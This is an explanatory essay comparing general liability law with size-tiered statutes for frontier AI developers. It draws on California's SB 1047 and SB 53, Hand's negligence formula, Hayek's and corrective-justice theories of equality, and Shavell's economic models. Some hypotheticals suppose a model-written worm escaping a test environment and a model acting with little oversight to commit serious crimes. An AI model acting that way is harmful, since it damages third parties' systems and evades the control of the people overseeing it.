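# General liability law or size-tiered rules for frontier AI developers

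## The two approaches and what separates them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. There are only a handful of them, most are very large, and lawmakers and legal scholars disagree about which law should govern the harm their models may cause. One approach relies on general liability law, the rules of tort and contract that apply to every person and firm regardless of size or industry. The other adds size-tiered obligations, which are legal duties that apply only above a stated threshold. The threshold may be based on the computing power used to train a model, the model's capability, or a measure of the company such as revenue, spending or number of users.

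### The companies

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as examples of the companies that dominate the field, several of them in close partnership with cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts five to ten American firms that build frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

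Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the close that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Two weeks later, onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) put its value at a little over $1.6 trillion. Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026), citing the prospectus, reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months.

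OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is still private. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and took in $10 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Part of the revenue gap between the two companies comes from different accounting, because OpenAI leaves out sales through other firms' platforms. In August 2026, OpenAI said it reached more than one billion weekly users and more than two million businesses, in a statement published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Google's Gemini has also reached a billion users, according to El Cronista's *Anthropic Goes Public* (2026).

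A high market value does not mean a company has cash available, however. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has promised its suppliers nearly $900 billion for computing, about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. OpenAI has $750 billion in payment obligations up to 2030 and $130 billion in liquid funds, according to onvista. Both the companies' enormous reach and the size of their obligations matter to the question of who pays for an accident.

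### Tort, contract and regulation

Tort law lets a person who has suffered harm sue whoever wrongfully caused it, usually for money. Judges made most of it, case by case, but legislatures can change it by statute, and each of the fifty American states has its own version. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a general duty under tort law to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. AI developers already have this duty, even without a statute on AI.

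Contract law enforces promises between parties. A bank that buys access to a model agrees to terms on price and permitted use, and often on who bears the loss if something goes wrong. Those terms generally bind only the bank and the developer. A contract can sometimes narrow the duty of care between its signers, but it does not create that duty. A hospital that loses its computers to an AI-written worm may never have dealt with the developer, in which case tort law is its main route to compensation.

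Regulation here means rules that a legislature or agency sets in advance. Companies may have to run tests, publish documents or obtain a licence before they act. Officials check whether companies comply and can seek penalties if they don't, even if no one has been harmed.

### How a negligence case works

Negligence is the most general tort, and the one the rest of the argument keeps returning to. A plaintiff (the person who sues) has to establish four things:

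- **Duty:** the defendant owed the plaintiff reasonable care.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than that.
- **Causation:** the breach led to the injury, and by a route close enough for the law to count it.
- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind the law compensates.

Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a hypothetical case that fits this pattern. Researchers at an AI company, while testing a new model's capabilities, prompt it to write a sophisticated computer worm. The worm escapes through a weakness in the test environment and damages millions of machines around the world. To win, the owners of those machines would have to prove four things: that the company owed them a duty of care because the danger to them was foreseeable, that its containment fell short of reasonable care, that the escape caused the damage to their own machines, and what that damage cost them.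 Some branches of tort law require less. Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took all reasonable care, and products liability, the law on defective goods, mixes strict rules with negligence-like ones.

The difficult word is "reasonable". The best-known attempt to pin it down comes from a shipping accident in New York harbor in January 1944. A barge called the Anna C, loaded with flour, broke loose from its pier after a tug's crew had worked on the mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was on board to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Was the barge's owner at fault for his absence? Judge Learned Hand wrote that no general rule could settle such a question, because the answer turns on three quantities that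 vary with the time and place. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Hand set them out in algebra. A precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss if it happens. He held that during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, in short January daylight, the owner should have had someone aboard. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

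Suppose a developer could add a layer of containment to its test environment for $3 million. Without it, there is a 1 percent chance that a worm escapes and does $500 million of damage. P × L is $5 million, which is more than the precaution costs, so a developer that omits it is negligent. If the same layer cost $8 million, omitting it would not be a breach. Real precautions seldom remove a risk entirely, so it makes sense to compare the cost with the *reduction* in expected loss. A $3 million layer that only halves the chance of escape saves $2.5 million on average, so omitting it would not be negligent under the formula.

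Courts do not usually do this calculation, and for a new technology, estimates of P may be off by more than a factor of ten. The formula is still a good guide to the logic of general liability law, and it has no term for the defendant's size or wealth. A model with a billion users may well call for more care than one with a thousand, because more can go wrong and more people could be harmed. But a start-up whose model is as dangerous as a trillion-dollar company's owes the same precautions.

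### Three choices inside one dispute

A legislature has three separate decisions to make, although people often argue about the two approaches as if there were a single choice between lawsuits and regulation of big AI companies. The first is whether the law covers everyone or only those above a threshold. The second is whether it acts before harm occurs (ex ante), through duties to test, report or obtain approval, or afterwards (ex post), through damages and penalties. The third is whether the victim or the state enforces it.

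These questions can be answered almost independently of one another. A rule that covers only large developers can still impose a duty of care, with damages after an accident. That was a large part of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (SB 1047, 2024), which the governor vetoed. A state agency can also act against an AI company under a statute that applies to businesses generally. The table compares these two arrangements with an ordinary lawsuit and with SB 53, the transparency law for frontier developers that California enacted a year after the veto.

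| Arrangement | Who is covered | When the law acts | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence suit | Everyone | After harm | The victim |
| SB 53 (California, in force since January 2026) | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above a revenue threshold | Mostly before harm: published safety plans and incident reports | The state |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Developers of models above a compute and cost threshold | Before harm (safety plans, audits) and after it (damages, penalties) | The state, with victims' existing rights to sue left in place |
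| Consumer protection agency applying a general statute | Nearly all businesses | Once a practice is under way, even if the injury is only likely | The state |

### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047, which both houses passed in August 2024, applied the central idea of negligence to a size tier. It covered a model if the training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. It also covered models that a company made by further training a covered model, if the extra training was itself large enough. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds.

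The developer of such a model had to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which the California Legislature defined narrowly. The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other grave harms of comparable severity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

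Developers had to meet ex ante requirements in addition to the duty of care. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely. Before release, it had to assess the model's risk of critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to hire an independent auditor each year and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

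The Attorney General was the main enforcer and could sue for damages, punitive damages and court orders. For violations that caused injury or property damage, or put public safety in imminent danger, the Attorney General could also seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's training compute cost, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, which are small sums for a company that earns $17 billion in a quarter, though damages could have been far larger. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court had to consider, among other factors, how its protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The bill voided contract terms that waived or shifted liability under it. It gave injured people no new right to damages but left their existing rights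 intact, and it might still have helped them because courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence.

How much of this was new is debatable. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that the duty of care may only have codified, more concretely, what developers already owed under general law.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, mostly because he objected to who it covered. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he wrote that the bill based coverage on a model's cost and computation rather than its actual risks. Smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, he argued, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security, while large models would face stringent standards even in their most basic uses. He agreed with the bill's supporters that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. State senator Scott Wiener,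 who wrote the bill, called the veto a defeat for people who want "massive corporations" to face public oversight, in a statement quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. That description fit his bill poorly, because its threshold measured the model and not the size of the corporation.

### Who holds which view

Few scholars in this debate want only one of the two approaches. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main tort for AI developers, and would let a plaintiff reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model plainly malfunctions. He concludes in the same article that ex ante regulation is urgently needed. He, van der Merwe and colleagues had earlier given tort law a subsidiary role and said they would probably choose regulation if forced to pick one.

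Those who put more weight on liability disagree about how strict it should be. Renee Henson has argued for strict liability when AI causes a catastrophe, and Gabriel Weil pairs strict liability with punitive damages. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, doubt that one rule can cover every case, and would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and a special statute according to the type of harm. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* is more skeptical. It warns that judges without technical expertise could shape the technology in unintended ways, and says legislatures can define the duties of care.

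Supporters of size-tiered rules disagree mainly about the threshold. SB 1047 used training compute and cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead use a feature of the company, such as its yearly spending on AI research and development. Newsom wanted rules based on risk, and in the month he vetoed the bill, he asked a group of academics for advice on how to govern the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote in response, took no side on any bill. It called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised lawmakers to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

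## Equal rules for unequal parties

Every threshold puts the companies on its two sides under different law, and many legal philosophers think that needs a special justification. Their starting point is formal equality, meaning the same legal rule for all parties, without regard to their wealth or power. Applied to frontier developers, the argument runs as follows:

1. The law should bind everyone by the same general rules.
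2. Tort and contract law already do so.
3. These rules restrain a giant as well as a small firm, because the care a company owes rises with the risk it creates and the damages it pays rise with the harm.
4. So the largest developers need no law of their own.

Each premise holds in some form, though usually a weaker one than the conclusion needs.

### What makes a law general

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known modern defense of general rules. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960; definitive edition 2011), he argued that a person who obeys such a rule does not submit to anyone's will, because the lawmaker did not know who the rule would apply to or in what circumstances. This is not true of a law that picks out particular people. Hayek also saw general rules as a practical safeguard, since lawmakers who have to live under their own rules seldom write oppressive ones. He wrote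 that because people differ, equal treatment leaves them in unequal positions. Haeffele and Storr, in *Beyond Hayekian Equality* (2023), interpret him as holding that equality under general rules is the only kind compatible with liberty.

Anatole France mocked this sort of equality in his novel *Le Lys rouge* (1894). The law's "majestic equality", in the translation printed in Harper's Magazine's *France on the Majesty of Law* (2007), forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges, beg in the streets and steal bread. The usual reply is that equality requires the law to treat like cases alike, not all cases alike. This defends the principle, but someone still has to decide which differences count, and the principle provides no way to do so. France's joke is also about a rule that burdens the weak. The closest parallel in AI is a uniform duty to buy expensive audits, which would hit start-ups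 hardest. His point supports relief for small firms but gives no reason to think that large ones are more dangerous.

Hayek thought a general rule could apply only to some people, such as the blind or those above a certain age, if it referred to a property that only some people have. His test was whether most people inside the group and most people outside it accept the distinction. It is a privilege if only the insiders favor it and discrimination if only the outsiders do.

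He also knew how easily a lawmaker can word a general rule to single out a known party. The German customs tariff of 1902 set a special rate for brown or dappled cows that were reared at least 300 meters above sea level and spent at least a month each summer above 800 meters. The description fitted Swiss cattle without naming Switzerland, and it let Germany get around a promise to give other countries equally good terms.

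A compute threshold can look a lot like the cow tariff. It doesn't name any company, but so few firms build frontier systems that every legislator who votes on it can list the ones it will cover. Hayek thought equality before the law was incompatible with helping or harming known people in a predictable way, and by that standard any size tier for AI is suspect. But so is a safety rule for large airliners, which predictably burdens Boeing and Airbus. The airliner rule differs from the cow tariff because carrying hundreds of passengers is relevant to the danger. Hayek dismissed appeals to a law's purpose as little more than evading the issue, and admitted that nobody had found a fully satisfactory criterion. If purpose is ignored, though, nearly every rule for a concentrated industry would fail his predictability test. His test of acceptance by insiders doesn't work well for a handful of companies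 either, since most of them might welcome a rule because it keeps challengers out.

He left more room for regulation than his reputation suggests. He accepted rules that set conditions for everyone who engages in an activity, such as a ban on phosphorus matches or required precautions for high-voltage power lines. He wrote that no general principle can settle whether such a rule makes sense, which depends on its costs and benefits. He expected that most would not, because people underestimate the costs and can never fully count the inventions a rule prevents. Still, a duty on anyone who trains a model capable of writing a destructive computer worm would be a general rule in his sense, even if only six companies could train one.

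A duty that depends on a company's size is harder to square with Hayek's views. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, he saw as little justification for policy against large size as for policy in favor of it, and he denied that any standard could show when a firm was too large. He also opposed the idea that big corporations should take on responsibilities that smaller ones do not have. He argued that managers who serve only their shareholders have little discretion, whereas managers with a duty to serve the public interest gain a power that nobody controls until the government steps in. This is a serious objection to vague social duties, but it has much less force against a requirement to publish a safety plan or report an accident, which gives managers hardly any new discretion.

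### Equality between plaintiff and defendant

Hayek was mainly concerned with how the state treats citizens. The argument also needs an account of the relationship between private parties, which the legal philosophers Ernest Weinrib and Arthur Ripstein have supplied. *Rights and Wrongs*, a review of Ripstein's earlier *Equality, Responsibility, and the Law*, attributes to him the view that a single principle of equality governs both relationships.

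A lawsuit makes one party answer to another. In *Correlativity, Personality, and the Emerging Consensus on Corrective Justice*, Weinrib (2001) says that the two are linked by a single injustice, which the defendant has done and the plaintiff has suffered. He treats them as having an equal capacity for rights and duties, and no obligation to pursue any particular purpose, however worthy. Ripstein's *Private Wrongs* starts from the idea that each of us is in charge of our own body and property and never of anyone else's. On his account, negligence is wrong because it exposes others to risks inconsistent with that independence.

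Steel explains in *Private Right and Public Right* (2025) that, on Weinrib's view, what one party owes another cannot depend on either party's wealth or need, or on a benefit to the public. If an AI-written worm destroys a hospital's records, the hospital has the same claim against a trillion-dollar developer as against a start-up. Less comfortably, the view also implies that a developer that could easily stop a rival's worm would owe the hospital no help, even to save lives, because Weinrib's private law contains no general duty of easy rescue.

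Actual private law mostly fits this picture, but not entirely. Courts expect less care from a child than from an adult, and they expect a driver to take more care around a pedestrian who is visibly blind. In many American states, a jury may consider the defendant's wealth when it sets punitive damages. *Private Law Exceptionalism?* (2018) argues, against the leading corrective justice theories, that formal equality is not the only way in which private parties can relate as equals. Steel's objection is more useful for AI. Several legal rules may express equal freedom equally well, and then other considerations have to decide between them, such as which rule gives clearer guidance or costs less to run. Equality between a developer and a hospital doesn't determine how many weeks of safety testing count as reasonable, so a legislature can set that number without violating the principle.

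Weinrib's account also concerns only what private parties owe each other. As Steel describes it, the state's duties of distributive justice operate outside private law. The theory bars courts from making a company pay a victim more just because the company is rich, but someone could accept all of it and still support a licensing statute for large developers.

### Innkeepers, carriers and grain elevators

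The common law, which is law made by judges, has never imposed the same duties on every business. For centuries it placed special duties on "public callings" such as innkeepers and common carriers, which transport goods or passengers for anyone who pays. They had to serve all comers on reasonable terms and, with few exceptions, were liable for goods lost in their charge even if they had been careful.

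The U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) is the leading American case on how far a legislature can extend this tradition. Illinois had capped what warehouses could charge for storing grain, but only in cities of at least 100,000 people, and Chicago was the only one in the state. Grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago's fourteen elevators on the way to the Atlantic coast. Nine firms controlled the elevators and published agreed prices every January.

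The Court upheld the law. It relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who wrote that private property "affected with a public interest" stops being purely private. It also cited an 1810 case holding that a London dock company had to charge reasonable rates because it had the only warehouses where importers could store wine before paying duty. The Court thought the elevator owners held a similar "virtual" monopoly. The owners also argued that the statute denied them equal protection of the laws, and the Court answered in a few lines that a state may regulate cab fares in Chicago without regulating them everywhere else. The Supreme Court reviewed and reaffirmed *Munn* in 1892, when it upheld New York's cap on grain elevator charges.

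So a threshold that in practice covered only one city and nine known firms survived an equality challenge. Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, thought the majority's reasoning had no limit. He wrote that the public also has an interest in housing, cotton cloth and printed books, and that by the same logic a legislature could fix the rent of every home. He was right that usefulness to the public alone justifies far too much. But the majority could rely on the narrower fact that shippers had almost no way to avoid the Chicago elevators. Frontier developers are about as few, but they compete, and most customers of one can switch to another.

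Courts also generally hold companies strictly liable for harm from certain dangerous activities, such as blasting rock or storing large amounts of explosives. The rule depends on the activity rather than the company's revenue, so it covers a two-person demolition crew as well as a mining conglomerate.

General liability law and size-tiered rules therefore differ in degree. General law already varies a firm's duties with the danger of its work and, for some trades, with the public's reliance on that work. It usually defines these distinctions in words, which courts apply case by case, whereas a modern statute sets a numerical threshold in advance.

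### When scale changes the risk

The premise that ordinary law restrains large and small firms alike has real force, because the care required under Hand's formula grows with the expected loss. Suppose a defect in a chatbot seriously injures one user in ten million each year, at an average loss of $1 million. With a billion users, the expected annual loss is $100 million, from 100 injuries. With a million users, it is $100,000. If removing the defect costs $5 million, the large company must do it and the small one need not. General law thus produces something like a size tier without setting a threshold. In practice, this depends on victims having the means to sue, on standard-form contracts leaving their claims intact, and on the company being able to pay.

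Supporters of special rules reply that scale can change the kind of risk as well as the amount. Imagine 1,000 hospitals, each with a 1 percent chance per year of an AI failure that costs it $1 million. If they use separate systems that fail independently, about ten hospitals have a failure in a typical year, and the total bill is about $10 million. If they all use one model with a shared flaw, nothing goes wrong in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year all 1,000 fail together at a cost of $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases:

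1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million = 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

Hand's formula is based only on the expected loss, so it requires the same spending on precautions in both situations. Most people would say the second is worse.

A defender of general law has a good answer, which is that the loss in the bad year would be greater than the total from 1,000 separate failures. When one hospital's computers go down, ambulances can drive to the next one, but when every hospital is down, patients die. That makes L larger, so the formula requires more care. This answer holds as long as courts count the extra harm and somebody can pay for it. It doesn't hold for losses that no plaintiff can recover, such as a breakdown of public order, or for damages larger than the company's assets. The case for special duties is therefore strong for failures that hit very many people at once, but much weaker for everyday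 injuries, however many there are, because ordinary damages can grow with the number of victims.

### Wealth, hazard and dependence

Even if that argument is right, "large" still needs a definition. People who call a developer too big for ordinary law may mean that it is wealthy, that its models could do great damage, or that society depends heavily on it. These traits often occur together but need not, and they justify different duties.

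Wealth may make testing or record-keeping requirements less burdensome for a company, but it does not make the company's models more dangerous. Hayek gave the example of a factory that loses money. If a small firm closes it, people accept the closure as inevitable, but if a large corporation does, there is an outcry because it "could have afforded" to keep the factory open. He thought the closure was equally sensible in both cases. In AI, there could even be a reason for stricter rules on poorer companies, since a company that could never pay for a catastrophe has less to fear from a lawsuit than one with billions to lose.

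The hazard a model poses depends on what it can do, who can get hold of it and how well its safeguards work. SB 1047 used training compute and cost as stand-ins for hazard, which was Newsom's main objection. If the aim is to prevent a disaster, regulators should measure hazard itself, even though it is much harder to measure than revenue. Hazard is a reason to require developers to test a model, guard it against theft and contain it.

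Dependence concerns what happens when a service stops or when its owner can dictate terms. Hayek thought it was the real source of power over other people. Sears Roebuck, then one of the hundred largest corporations in the world, had changed the habits of millions, but in his view its only power over them was to offer things they preferred to buy. But a small firm or labor union that controls an essential service can force a whole community to accept its demands. He wanted the law to curb the power of monopolists of any size to give different customers different terms.

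He conceded that size alone does harm in one situation, when a company is so big that the government cannot let it fail. Investors then treat the company as safer than its smaller rivals, which gives it an unearned advantage. He proposed taking away the government's power to rescue such a company. The same problem could arise in AI. Anthropic has made such large commitments to its computing suppliers that its collapse would hurt them even if no Claude model had ever injured anyone. This dependence might justify financial supervision, or a duty to give notice before withdrawing a model. But neither the dependence nor a trillion-dollar valuation is evidence that a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

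### Two firms with the same model

The difference matters most when the measures give different results. Suppose two firms release equally capable models, either of which could help a skilled attacker write a devastating computer worm. Firm A has $600 million in annual revenue and firm B has $20 million. If a statute requires outside testing, a published safety plan and incident reports only from developers of such models with more than $500 million in revenue, only firm A has to comply.

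Hayek's principles count against the revenue threshold. If releasing this kind of model is dangerous enough to need rules, they should cover everyone who does it, and if the burdens of the rules outweigh their benefits, A should be exempt too. The threshold also fails his test that both sides must accept it, if B is happy with the exemption and A objects.

Weinrib and Ripstein's theory concerns what each firm owes the people it injures, which must be the same for A and B. A hospital that loses its records to B's model is wronged as much as one that loses them to A's. A statute that made damages easier for A's victims to obtain merely because A is richer would be unjust under their theory. The theory provides little basis for objecting to a duty that A owes only to the state, so it neither supports the testing requirement nor rules it out.

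Under ordinary negligence law, whether A must take more precautions than B depends largely on the type of accident. If user numbers are proportional to revenue, A has thirty times as many users as B. Suppose everyday errors cost A's users $30 million a year and B's users $1 million, and a $2 million precaution would prevent a tenth of the losses. The precaution would save $3 million at A and $100,000 at B, so only A has to take it. User numbers matter much less for the worm, because one attacker is enough and can choose whichever model has the weaker safeguards. If the exemption leads B to test less, B's model may well become the more dangerous of the two. And if B publishes its model for anyone to download, its number of paying customers is almost useless for estimating how many people can misuse it.

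Under the tradition behind *Munn*, whether a firm has a public calling would depend on whether the people who rely on it have an alternative. If A is one of six interchangeable chatbot companies, while B, the smaller firm, runs the only system that a region's ambulance dispatchers know how to use, then B is the one with a public calling.

The remaining argument for the revenue threshold is the cost of complying. If testing and paperwork cost $2 million a year, they take a third of one percent of A's revenue but 10 percent of B's, which could be enough to keep B out of the market. This is France's complaint about equal rules, applied to business, and it is a legitimate reason to go easier on B. But an exemption would put the risk on the people B's model might injure, who have not agreed to it. A legislature could instead base the testing requirement on how dangerous a model is and use revenue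 only to set the amount of paperwork. Both firms would then have to test for the worst hazards, but B would get help paying for the tests and could file a shorter report.

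## When liability works better than regulation, and when it does not

A rule that makes developers test dangerous models is worth having only if the threat of paying damages would not lead them to test enough anyway. Economists were studying this question long before it came up for AI, and much of their work builds on that of Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School.

### Four things that decide the choice

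*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or safety rules control a risk better.

One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the party that creates the danger, which helps when that party understands the danger best. An agency could hardly know, for example, how likely a tree felled in a particular backyard is to land on the neighbor's garage. Regulation does better when the danger is obvious to everyone, as with fast driving near a school, or when assessing it takes medical or ecological expertise that an agency can gather more easily than a firm.

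The ability to pay also matters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so damages give it no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. This favors regulation even for large firms. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell notes that they too can often do more harm than they could pay for.

Regulation also works better when a firm is likely to avoid being sued. Victims may be unable to trace an illness to its source, the harm may appear only after many years, or it may be spread so thinly that no single victim finds it worthwhile to sue.

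The last factor, administrative cost, favors liability because courts get involved only after an accident, while a regulator has to write rules and send inspectors even if nothing goes wrong.

Shavell thought the law roughly followed this pattern. Tort law alone governs most everyday accidents, such as a collision on the sidewalk, while agencies regulate many threats to health and the environment. He called the fit very approximate, because interest groups also influence what governments regulate.

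### Why both together can beat either alone

Shavell also built a mathematical model to find the best mix, published as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). Each party in the model spends an amount x on care. The probability that it causes an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises, and h is the harm an accident would do. The ideal amount of care minimizes the total cost to society:

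x + p(x) × h

A party that faces only liability has a different sum to minimize. It has assets y and expects victims to sue with probability q, so its own expected cost is

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If q is below 1, or if the harm exceeds the party's assets, the party spends too little on care.

Regulation fails for another reason. The regulator knows how harms are distributed across the group but not how much harm any one party would do, so it has to set the same standard for everyone. Its best choice is the standard that suits a party of average danger, which is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

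In Shavell's numerical example, the possible harm ranges evenly from $10,000 to $100,000. The chance of an accident is p(x) = e^(−x/10), where x is the number of dollars spent on care, so each extra $10 of care cuts that chance by about 63 percent. The table shows how much three parties would spend on care under his formulas, to the nearest dollar.

| Harm the party could cause | Ideal care | Regulation alone | Liability alone (assets of $80,000, 90% chance of suit) | Liability alone (assets of $60,000, 50% chance of suit) |
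|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69 | $86 | $68 | $62 |
| $55,000 | $86 | $86 | $85 | $79 |
| $100,000 | $92 | $86 | $89 | $80 |

With a 90 percent chance of suit, liability alone works better than regulation alone, but the best policy combines liability with a regulatory minimum of $70 spent on precautions. That minimum affects only parties that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already makes the others spend more. If the chance of suit drops to 65 percent and assets to $70,000, the best minimum rises to $76. With a 50 percent chance of suit and $60,000 in assets, liability never makes anyone spend more than about $80, so the regulator has to set the full $86 standard and liability adds nothing.

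So using liability and regulation together is best when liability is weakened but still has some force. The minimum standard can then be lower than it would be without liability. The model leaves out administrative costs and assumes that everyone obeys the regulator.

Shavell's model also helps explain what a size tier is for. The regulator in the model sets one standard because it cannot tell dangerous parties from safe ones. A threshold based on compute or capability is an attempt to tell them apart. If it works, the regulator can demand more care from parties that could do more harm than they can pay for. Under liability, these parties' spending on care stops rising once the harm they could do (h) exceeds their assets (y). If the threshold tracks danger badly, the regulator loses this advantage.

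Shavell's case for using liability and regulation together depends on some victims not suing or some firms being unable to pay. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen made a case for combining them that holds even if every victim sues and every firm can pay in full (*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, 1987; published in the *American Economic Review*, 1990). They studied negligence and assumed that the firm doesn't know in advance exactly how much care a court will require.

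This uncertainty can lead a developer to test too little or too much. Suppose a developer has tested a model for the ideal length of time, so that one more week would cost $1 million and reduce expected harm by $1 million. The developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a court would find its testing inadequate. It therefore expects to pay for only half of any harm, and the extra week saves it $500,000 in expected damages. The week also makes a finding of negligence slightly less likely. If expected harm is $20 million and the chance of such a finding falls by one percentage point, the developer saves another $200,000. The total saving of $700,000 is less than the week costs, so the developer will test too little. But if the legal standard is fairly clear, an extra week might reduce the chance of a negligence finding by ten percentage points. That would save $2 million on top of the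 $500,000, and the developer would test for too long.

In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad and colleagues proved the general result that firms take too little care when they are very uncertain about the legal standard, and too much when they are slightly uncertain. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later added a mild assumption that the proof needed. A regulatory minimum always raises care, so it helps only when uncertainty is great. Even then, the minimum should be below the ideal level of care, because liability will lead firms to raise their care to that level. The paper's example of great uncertainty was genetic engineering, which was new at the time. Frontier AI is similar now, since courts have only begun to decide what reasonable care requires when a company trains or releases a model.

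Another reason to use both liability and regulation is that money never fully compensates victims for death or serious injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that in such cases, negligence liability alone can be inefficient if potential victims can change their exposure to risk, and that the best policy may add safety standards.

### Gap-filler or centerpiece

Two of Shavell's factors favor regulating the worst harms from frontier AI, because a developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe and victims may never trace a loss to a particular model. Administrative cost matters less than usual, since an agency would have only a handful of companies to inspect. The knowledge factor is harder to apply because developers know far more about their models than any agency does, but even they don't understand the risks well.

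Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law as a stopgap until legislatures pass real regulation and as a supplement afterwards. Some harms are hard to sue over. A person whose bank password is stolen with the help of a model may never learn that AI was involved, and election interference causes no injury that a court can easily put a price on. Most good claims settle before judgment, so judges get few chances to develop the law. Liability's deterrent effect also depends on how each company judges its own risk, while a safety rule applies regardless of that judgment. The company most eager to release a model may be the one that most underestimates the danger.

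They also see strengths in tort law. Courts can decide what care was due after seeing what went wrong, while an agency has to keep its rules up to date with the technology. Companies may also find courts across many states harder to influence than one central agency. Because following regulations does not normally rule out a finding of negligence, companies have a reason to do more than the regulations require.

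Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that this gets the priorities backwards. He sees the core problem as developers imposing risks on third parties without paying for them. Economists call this a negative externality, and the textbook remedy is to charge whoever creates it. A tax works well for climate change because scientists can measure a ton of carbon dioxide but cannot trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI, because nobody can measure how much risk a training run adds, but people will often be able to trace an accident to the model that caused it.

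Weil wants strict liability because he expects courts to ask only narrow questions in a negligence case. His later article, *The case for AI liability* (2025), gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. Similarly, he expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used established safety methods, but not whether it should have built such a model at all. A developer that has to pay for harm even if it was careful has a reason to consider both questions and to look for safety methods that no rule yet requires. He argues that regulators can't just write the right rules, because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe.

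Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability could deter useful work, since developers capture only part of the benefit their models bring to society. Weil would rather subsidize those benefits directly, through grants or prizes, than reduce developers' liability for the harm they cause. That is sound in principle, but it assumes governments will set the subsidies at roughly the right level.

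For disasters too large for any company to pay for, Weil would add punitive damages after near misses, meaning accidents that did limited harm but could easily have been catastrophic. Shavell argues in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) that ordinary liability does not require the state to estimate expected harm, because injurers pay for the harm that occurs. Weil's scheme would give up this advantage, one of liability's main ones, because a jury would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. He answers that regulators have to make the same estimate, earlier and with less information. But a regulator can require a cheap precaution without knowing whether the risk is 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000, whereas a jury that mistook one for the other would set damages ten times too high or too low.

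### Does liability make developers look for danger?

Weil's argument depends on developers finding and fixing risks that outsiders can't see. Negligence law may discourage them from looking, because a company that investigates a danger creates records that a plaintiff can later use against it. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 but thought legislatures could address it, for example by requiring companies to document risks or by replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks.

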